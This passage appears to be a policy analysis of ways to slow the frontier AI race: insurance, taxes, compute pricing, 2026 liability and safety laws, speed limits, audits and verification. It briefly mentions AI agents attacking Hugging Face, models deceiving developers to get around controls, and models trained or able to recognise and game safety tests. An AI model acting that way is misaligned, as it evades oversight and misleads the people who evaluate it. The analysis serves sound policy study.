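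A liability insurer loses money when its customers lose lawsuits, not whenever they do harm, so its incentives depend on liability law. Some cyber insurers have found it cheaper to help customers avoid liability than to prevent attacks. Strict liability makes it harder to avoid liability without preventing harm. Under negligence law, courts tend to judge companies by their industry's usual practice, so if one insurer covers a whole industry, safety research that improves the usual practice could expose the insurer's own customers to more claims. However, Geistfeld (2026) warns in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could make insurance so much more expensive that it harms the people it is meant to protect.

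Trout compares two ways to design an insurance requirement.

| | Weak requirement | Strong requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy cover | Many developers and deployers | A few frontier developers |
| Harms | A wide range, many of them small | Named catastrophic risks |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may exclude catastrophes | Insurers must cover threats such as biological weapons and infrastructure failure |
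| Who may sell it | Any insurer, including the developer's own subsidiary | Financially strong insurers outside the company |

Under the weak requirement, the largest developers would insure themselves through subsidiaries, which would have little reason to challenge their parent companies. Under the strong requirement, hardly any insurers may want to sell the cover. Trout expects premiums of 6 to 10 percent of the insured sum for policies of a few hundred million dollars, and expects few or no insurers to offer policies much above $500 million. He would have the government encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own, and threaten to make the insurance industry create a joint pool if the developers don't. At 10 percent, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year. A frontier developer could afford that, but the policy would pay for only a fifth of the harm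 in the limited-assets example.

Insurers also have to price dangers they have never seen. They have coped fairly well with large cyberattacks, which they expected, but badly with the 2001 terrorist attacks and the long Covid lockdowns, which they did not. The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers could tell a careful AI company from a careless one. Trout replies that premiums could still depend on rough signs of risk, such as how widely a company's models are used. A premium based on usage would discourage a company from expanding but give it no reason to take more care.

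A mutual insurer would weaken the hazard externality, because its members would pay for each other's accidents, as reactor owners do under the Price-Anderson Act, but it would not change the reward for being first. Insurance could still slow the race if the law required developers to buy it before training a dangerous model, as Weil also proposes. The requirement would be close to a licence, because no developer could start training such a model until an insurer agreed to sell it a policy.

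### Charging for danger in advance

A tax doesn't depend on an accident or a lawsuit. A Pigouvian tax, named after Arthur Pigou, equals the harm that an activity does to others. In the three-firm example, each firm that speeds up imposes an expected loss of 8 on its two rivals and 400 on the public, so the tax would be 408. A tax of 3 would be enough to deter the firm, since speeding up earns it only 2 after its own expected loss. The government doesn't need an exact figure when the harm is so much larger than the private gain, but it does when the two are close, because too high a tax would then stop work that does more good than harm.

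Choosing what to tax is hard. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a tax on electricity encourages companies to use less of it, while a tax on reserved grid capacity encourages them to use it more steadily. Neither tax gives companies a reason to test their models for dangerous abilities. A tax on all computing power would also fall on safety research, and if the government exempted that research, companies would have a reason to relabel other work as safety research. Companies can also move their computing to a country with lower taxes.

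Taxes have practical advantages over new regulations. Tax authorities already know how to audit companies, and the US Senate can pass tax bills with a simple majority through budget reconciliation. The revenue can also pay for regulators and evaluators, even if the tax doesn't change what companies do. But American proposals so far have mostly concerned electricity, jobs and the distribution of wealth. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use, and Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax, based on the shares of large AI companies, to start a public wealth fund.

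A tax could weaken the contest effect if it fell on the prize. In Gan's main scenario, the prize makes up half of what the industry is worth. A tax that took two-thirds of the prize and spared the rest of each lab's business would reduce that share to a quarter, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 49 percent. A tax that took the same fraction of everything, as a levy on shares roughly does, would leave the labs' choices in the model unchanged, because the winner's proportional lead would stay the same. In practice, the government would have to separate the prize from ordinary profit, and a founder who wants to win for reasons other than money might not slow down at all.

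A tax on danger alone would have to be very large to outweigh the prize. Gan doesn't model taxes, but his equations imply that each lab would slow to the pace of the common rule only if it had to count a catastrophe as a loss of about 11 times the three labs' combined value. If the labs were worth $4 trillion together, a lab would owe more than $400 billion for each percentage point it added to the chance of catastrophe. No lab could pay that, so the tax would in effect limit how fast labs could go.

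### The price of computing power

A government could also change the price of what AI companies buy. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model firms that divide computing power between performance, which helps them win, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely. When the firms are identical, a higher price makes a disaster less likely only if

θ > α/β.

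Here α measures how strongly safety responds to computing power, β measures how strongly performance does, and θ measures how much safety falls as performance improves.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the firms double the computing power they use for safety and for performance. If θ is 1.5, the odds of avoiding a disaster fall by 16 percent, so cheap computing power is dangerous and a tax would help. If θ is 0.5, the odds rise by 19 percent and a tax would do harm. Jensen and colleagues note that researchers have studied how safety responds to computing power far less than how performance does, so a government that taxed chips for the sake of safety could easily make things worse.

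Subsidies to a single firm can also backfire. A small discount may lead the firm to improve performance faster than safety. If the discount is so large that rivals can no longer compete, the firm can stop rushing, and in the model the chance of disaster approaches zero. But the government has then chosen the winner, and the model leaves out what that firm might do with its power.

Choosing the right firm to support is also difficult. Where safety and performance conflict strongly, Jensen and colleagues find that supporting the more productive firm is often better, because helping the weaker one makes the race closer. Supporting the more cautious firm usually helps if it is much more cautious than its rivals, but often does harm if it is only slightly more cautious.

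Subsidies for safety research address a different problem, free riding, so Weil recommends prizes and public funding. The funding wouldn't reduce the reward for speed. In Gan's model, labs offset part of the safety gain by racing faster, but most of the gain remains.

### A fee that companies might volunteer to pay

Taxes need a government that can collect them from every competitor, and no government can do that worldwide. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes a voluntary substitute. A neutral matchmaker would help rival labs to share data, computing power and some technical discoveries. Such deals make the labs more valuable but also bring AGI sooner, so the matchmaker would charge a fee equal to the extra expected damage and spend it on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. The fee is

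r = λe^(−λτ) · D · 2(k − 1)/μ,

where λ is the rate at which safety research reduces the danger, τ is the time left before launch, D is the damage from a disaster, k − 1 is the proportion by which the deal raises the labs' value, and μ is how fast that value grows anyway.

Suppose two labs are worth $1 trillion each and a deal makes both 2 percent more valuable. If their value grows by 20 percent a year, each will be ready to launch about a tenth of a year sooner. With λ at 10 percent a year and five years to go, the lost time adds about 1.2 percentage points to the chance of disaster. If a disaster would cost $1 trillion, the fee would be $12 billion, and the labs would still pay it because the deal is worth $40 billion to them.

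Kapelko expects labs to have ample reason to join, but that depends on how much damage a disaster would cause. With the same numbers, the fee exceeds the labs' gain once the damage passes about $3.3 trillion. The labs would then refuse the deal, which does no harm in itself but would leave the matchmaker with no money for research when the danger is greatest.

The scheme also fails if the research it pays for makes AI more capable. A technique that helps models follow instructions, for example, can make them both safer and more useful. Kapelko shows that when this overlap is too large, making the matchmaker bigger doesn't solve the problem. Even when the scheme works, whoever arrives first still takes the prize, and the fee covers only the speed added by the scheme's own deals, not the danger the labs were already creating.

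### The law in late 2026

The European Union has extended strict liability to AI through its general law on defective products. The revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 counts software as a product, and makers of defective products must compensate people for injuries, damaged property and lost personal data even if they were careful. Courts can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof too difficult. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers only products that reach the market after that date. Only individuals can claim compensation, not companies, so the directive would not have helped Hugging Face.

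In 2022, the European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made negligence easier to prove. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

In the United States, people harmed by AI rely mostly on ordinary state law. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have let the state sue developers over catastrophic harm, but the governor vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety policies and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. These penalties are tiny compared with a frontier developer's revenue, though they may affect its reputation. Another California law, in force since January 2026, bars companies from arguing in their defense that an AI system acted autonomously. In Congress, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley's AI LEAD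 Act, introduced in 2025, would let people sue over defective AI systems as they can over other defective products. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced the same year, would protect developers from some lawsuits in return for disclosure.

The largest test of existing law began on 14 October 2026, when Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust and then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping users plan attacks. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections". Florida had sued in June and the Canadian province of British Columbia in September. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports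 that the eight states coordinated their suits and share lawyers but filed separately. Different courts may therefore rule differently.

The states rely on consumer protection law, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI, saying its hurting kids* (2026). This law largely concerns how a company treats and informs its customers, and OpenAI could address some of the complaints by changing what it says about ChatGPT. Victims of an attack that a user planned with ChatGPT are closer to the bystanders in the theory of externalities. So are victims of the agents described in the headline of Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). A ruling that OpenAI is liable for harm to such people would change developers' incentives more than a ruling about misleading advertisements.

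Any payments the states win from OpenAI may be small for a company of its size. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, notes that the suits follow an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* reports that the same legal approach won $942 million from Meta. Even the larger figure is 1.3 percent of the $1.4 trillion valuation at which OpenAI was reportedly seeking investment. But the states may also demand changes to the product, which could cost OpenAI more than the payments if they drove customers away. OpenAI says it wants rules for the whole industry and "not just one company". It has an obvious interest in saying so, but if only OpenAI had to make its chatbot more cautious, users who disliked the change could move to a competitor.

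## Common standards, audits and speed limits

A common rule takes some decisions about risk away from every competitor at once, unlike damages, premiums and taxes. Disclosure rules make companies publish their tests and results, so customers, recruits and insurers can reward care they couldn't see before. Minimum standards make every company take the same precautions. Audits make it more likely that someone notices a breach, but they add no new duty. Licensing requires a company to show that a model is safe before training or releasing it. A speed limit restricts how fast models may improve.

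The three-firm example shows how a safety standard differs from a speed limit. Each firm that speeds up earns 6 and adds 4 points to the chance that everyone loses a stake of 100. Suppose precautions that cost a firm 3 would cut its 4 points to 1.5. No firm would buy them alone, because they would save it only 2.5. If a standard makes all three buy them, each avoids 7.5 in expected losses for a cost of 3 and ends at −1.5 instead of −6, and the public's expected loss falls from 1,200 to 450. All three still speed up, because each firm gains 1.5 by doing so, whatever the others do. A speed limit would remove the rest of the danger, but customers would wait longer for what the firms are building.

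### What the laws require

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Anyone who releases one must publish a short report on it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety policy, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts these public reports with the European Union's rules, under which developers give similar information to regulators.

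SB 53 also gives a company's own promises some legal force. A large developer that breaks its safety policy risks a penalty of up to $1 million. But a policy that promises little is easy to follow, and the developer can weaken its policy at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The duty to report incidents is narrower than it sounds. The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face killed nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so most of the law's definition of a critical safety incident would not cover it. The remaining part covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the attack fits that description.

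New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety policies and report incidents within 72 hours. It also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Legislators in California and New York first proposed stronger rules. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that earlier Californian proposals included outside audits and a "kill switch". An analysis for the California State Assembly records that amendments cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made companies' assessments of their internal models confidential. The New York bill, as passed by legislators in June 2025, would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk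 of critical harm. The governor signed it only after legislators agreed to drop that ban and reduce the fines.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to a minimum standard. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses a systemic risk. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. It can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

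| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Type of rule | Effect on speed | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force | Disclosure | Almost none | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | In force from January 2027 | Disclosure | Almost none | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | Minimum standard | Some, through testing | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
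| Amodei's five principles | Outline for a law | All five types | Direct | None fixed |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced, not passed | Ban and pause, then licensing | Direct | 20 years in prison |

For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion in Europe and about $1 million in California. If releasing a month early were worth $100 million to that company, only the European fine could deter it.

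### Proposals that would slow development

Amodei wrote in June 2026 that safety advocates had concentrated on transparency laws and export controls because little else had seemed possible. His November outline goes much further. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out the five principles:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
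2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test frontier models, and the government can block a release, a training run or internal use.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human involvement.
5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

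The first three principles mostly raise the minimum that companies spend on safety, although a power to block can also delay a company. The last two address the race itself. For the fourth, Amodei suggests a waiting period during which developers may not use a much more capable new model to improve its successors.

Such a wait slows development little at first, but more as research becomes automated. Suppose a new model makes research twice as fast as the old one did, and building its successor takes 120 days with the new model's help. If developers must wait 14 days before using the new model, and keep using the old one in the meantime, the successor takes 127 days. With a 90-day wait, it takes 165. If automated research could one day produce a successor in hours, and each model had to help build the next, a 14-day wait would still limit developers to about 26 new models a year, and a 90-day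 wait to four.

Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes the difference as a sign of pressure from investors, a few weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading on the stock market. The difference is roughly what one would expect if a company could manage a short wait alone but a long one only if its rivals waited too. But Amodei calls the 14-day wait an experiment that may grow longer, so caution about an untried rule could also explain the difference.

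Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improve. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that six weeks is "very substantial" when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. No law required this sacrifice, and rivals have shown little sign of following. A day before the announcement, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

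The fifth principle is the hardest to turn into law, because there is no agreed measure of how fast capabilities advance. A limit on computing power is easier to enforce, but better methods can improve capabilities without more computing power. A limit on test scores would reward companies for making their models look worse. Whatever the measure, a statutory limit would at least spare companies the antitrust risk of agreeing on a limit among themselves.

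In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose a permanent ban on AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out humanity's disempowerment. Development of other advanced AI would pause until a new federal department had written rules. After that, developers would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Companies that broke the ban would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

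Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the bill covers much more than its title suggests. The bill would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six "precursor" traits, the first being the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors have said that today's models can automate research, so by their own account the bill would outlaw systems already in use. It also provides criminal penalties for reckless as well as intentional violations. A pause is partly meant to stop current frontier systems, but a ban on possession could also affect customers who run such a model and have no part in the AI race.

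The bill lapses when this Congress ends in January, unless its sponsors reintroduce it. Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, and he thinks some Republicans might support it. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expects President Trump to veto any regulation that Democrats pass.

### Ways that rules fail

A company that has to pass a test has a reason to pass it as cheaply as possible. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run cleanly only during the test. An AI developer could train a model to refuse the particular questions in a biosecurity test but still answer similar ones. Models can also recognise some tests without the developer intending it, so even an honest developer may get a misleading result. If a waiting period applies only to models with significantly greater capabilities, a developer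 could avoid it by building a series of models that each improve slightly on the last. A regulator could close this loophole by comparing each model with the last one that had completed the full waiting period.

Auditors may go easy on whoever pays them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then polluted less. The companies that signed the White House Accord choose their own auditors, as the Gujarat plants normally did. A common pool would be easy to arrange for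 six companies, but AI audits would be harder to recheck because they have no measurement as simple as a smokestack reading.

Thresholds go out of date in two ways. As computing gets cheaper, more ordinary models cross a fixed threshold, while better methods let dangerous ones stay below it. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a model that needed 10²⁶ calculations three years later with about 4 × 10²⁴, which is below both the Californian and the European thresholds. California's Department of Technology must recommend updated definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. The European Commission can change its threshold itself and can also designate individual models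 that fall below it.

SB 53's revenue threshold exempts small companies from most of the paperwork, but it also exempts a start-up that has raised billions of dollars from investors and sells nothing yet, even though that start-up may be racing as hard as any other developer.

Established companies can also shape rules to suit themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. Even a sincere company can benefit from the rules it proposes. Evaluators already work inside Anthropic, so a law requiring them would demand almost nothing new of it, while its rivals would have to start from scratch. In other respects the outline does not look like regulatory capture. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei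 wants states to stay free to pass stricter laws in most areas and doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. An industry writing rules to suit itself would probably ask for the opposite on both points.

Rules need enforcement, and governments can free ride too. Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. The state would pay for the whole case, but most of the benefit of preventing a catastrophe would go to people elsewhere, since Californians make up about half a percent of the world's population. California also collects taxes from the companies SB 53 covers and would prefer them not to leave. Rivalry helps a little, since a company has a selfish reason to report a competitor's breach. SB 53 also protects employees who work on critical safety risks and report violations, though an amendment removed contractors from that protection.

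### Private regulators that compete

Governments rarely have enough people who understand frontier models, and they write rules slowly. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a solution in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government would decide what outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum rate of some kind of accident. It would license private regulators to achieve them, and every AI company would have to hire one. The regulators would choose their own methods and compete for customers.

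Hadfield and Clark expect this competition to produce better ways of overseeing AI, because a regulator that found a cheaper or less intrusive test would win business. Private regulators could also pay salaries that governments can't, and one regulator could serve a company in several countries. The government would have the more manageable job of checking a few regulators' results.

Companies may choose whichever regulator asks least of them. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to take away the licence of a regulator that misses its targets. That works for harms frequent enough to show up in statistics. But a regulator whose methods did nothing to prevent a once-in-a-century catastrophe would probably have a perfect record until the catastrophe happened. Regulators would also have few frontier developers as clients. If three regulators shared six developers equally, losing one would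 cost a regulator half its income.

How the government pays regulators also matters. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, simulated such a market and found that paying regulators only for catching unsafe companies works badly. Companies learn to behave when oversight is strict, so the regulators stop earning and lose their reason to improve their methods. The market worked better when the government paid regulators unless it found that they had missed something they should have caught. The government would then have to do some checking itself, which would require some of the expertise that the market is meant to spare it from needing.

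Amodei's second principle includes part of this idea by letting licensed organisations carry out the tests. The government still decides whether to block a model, which limits the damage a lenient tester can do.

### Rivals in other countries

A national rule can still help when a foreign developer ignores it. Suppose one firm is foreign in the version of the three-firm example where speed only takes prize money from rivals. If the other two obey a speed limit, each loses 4 to the danger the foreign firm adds and 3 to the prize money it takes. Each ends at −7, compared with −12 if all three race, and the public's expected loss is 400 instead of 1,200. The two firms would be worse off under the rule only if the foreign firm could take more than 8 in prize money from each. People would put that figure far above 8 if they think the first company to build AGI will dominate for good, and far below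 8 if they expect latecomers to copy it quickly.

Governments can also extend a rule beyond their borders. The EU's AI rules apply to any developer that puts its model on the European market, wherever the developer is based. This gives a Chinese or American company a reason to test the models it sells in Europe, but has little effect on a model it uses only in its own research at home.

For the race between states, RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* offers some hope even where a single choice would lead both to hurry. In its one-choice version, hurrying wins if the gain from better odds, (0.5 − x)(A − B), exceeds the shared loss c. Abraham and colleagues also let the two countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Suppose each is patient until the other hurries and then hurries for good, and suppose their income before AGI doesn't depend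 on speed. A country that cheats then gains better odds only if AGI arrives in that same round, but brings on the danger of a race either way. Patience can last if

q(0.5 − x)(A − B) < c,

where q is the chance that AGI arrives in any one round.

With a gain of 12 and a shared loss of 8, two countries would both hurry if they chose only once. In the repeated game, they can stay patient as long as q, the chance that AGI arrives in a given round, is below two-thirds. If the shared loss is only 1, q has to be below about 8 percent. A round can stand for the time it takes to notice cheating. If AGI has a 5 percent chance of arriving each month, the countries have about 21 months to detect cheating when the shared loss is 8, and about seven weeks when it is 1. Countries that fear a catastrophe less therefore need better monitoring.

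The model assumes that both countries see the same danger and that hurrying affects who reaches AGI first but not when it arrives. If hurrying also brought AGI sooner, there would be less time to respond. Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), is more pessimistic. Its basic game between the United States and China ends in mutual sabotage, and the prospect of decisive weapons or pre-emptive strikes makes matters worse. Cooperation becomes possible once the model includes existential and systemic risks that build up over time.

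Some developers describe preferences that fit the more hopeful case. A press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as supporting a pause if he knew that other countries and companies had also paused. Because he would need to know that the others had paused, the value of such a promise depends on how well their pauses can be verified.

### Can anyone verify a limit on computing power?

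Large data centres are hard to hide, and inspectors wouldn't have to check every chip inside them. If a forbidden training run used 1 percent of a country's registered chips, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of those chips 95 percent of the time.

That calculation fails for chips the inspectors don't know about. Grunewald and Fist (2025), writing for the Center for a New American Security, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. That wide range shows how poorly outsiders can count chips now. The Chip Security Act, one of three bills on chips and export controls that Amodei supports, would require exported chips to be able to confirm their location.

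Counting chips also doesn't show what they are doing. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six ways to check this without revealing a developer's secrets. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on separate devices attached to them, and three on people, including whistleblowers. The researchers think a combination could eventually give states confidence, but engineers have yet to build or security-test some of the most important technology. So in late 2026, governments could probably verify that nobody was secretly building a huge new data centre, but they could not reliably verify a waiting period, because that would require knowing which model a developer's researchers were using inside an existing data centre.

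Amodei proposes slowing China's AI development by blocking its access to chips and foreign data centres, protecting model weights, and stopping rivals from training their models on the outputs of American ones. These measures need no agreement with China and would give American companies more time to be careful. They could also make such an agreement harder to reach, since a government that thinks the other side wants to keep it permanently behind has less reason to let inspectors in.

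### What common rules cost

Delaying AI means losing some of its benefits, even when the delay makes development safer. Suppose better AI would add $1 trillion a year to the value of what the world produces. A rule that delayed it by six months would cost $500 billion. If a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, the rule would be worthwhile only if it lowered the chance of one by more than half a percentage point. People who think a catastrophe is very unlikely can reasonably reject the rule. The loss would be smaller if the rule covered only new frontier models, because businesses would still be learning to use the existing ones. It would be larger if a delayed model would have found treatments for diseases that kill people in the meantime.

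Rules can also keep out newcomers. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) found in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* that the EU's 2018 privacy law drove about a third of apps out of Google's app store and halved the number of new ones. That law applied to companies of every size, whereas SB 53 and the RAISE Act place most of their duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A moratorium on new data centres, which Sanders proposed in a March bill (U.S. Senate, 2026), would be much harder on newcomers. It would slow the whole industry, but companies with existing data centres could keep using them.

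A country that slows its own companies loses some of its lead, which is why Shulman opposes the United States pausing alone. If the best foreign developer is six months behind and doesn't slow down, a six-month delay eliminates the lead, and any remaining danger then comes from two developers at the frontier instead of one. A government that doesn't know how its rivals would respond could start with a short waiting period and lengthen it if foreign developers slowed too. For this to work, the companies it regulates would have to expect it to shorten the wait again if foreign developers didn't slow down.
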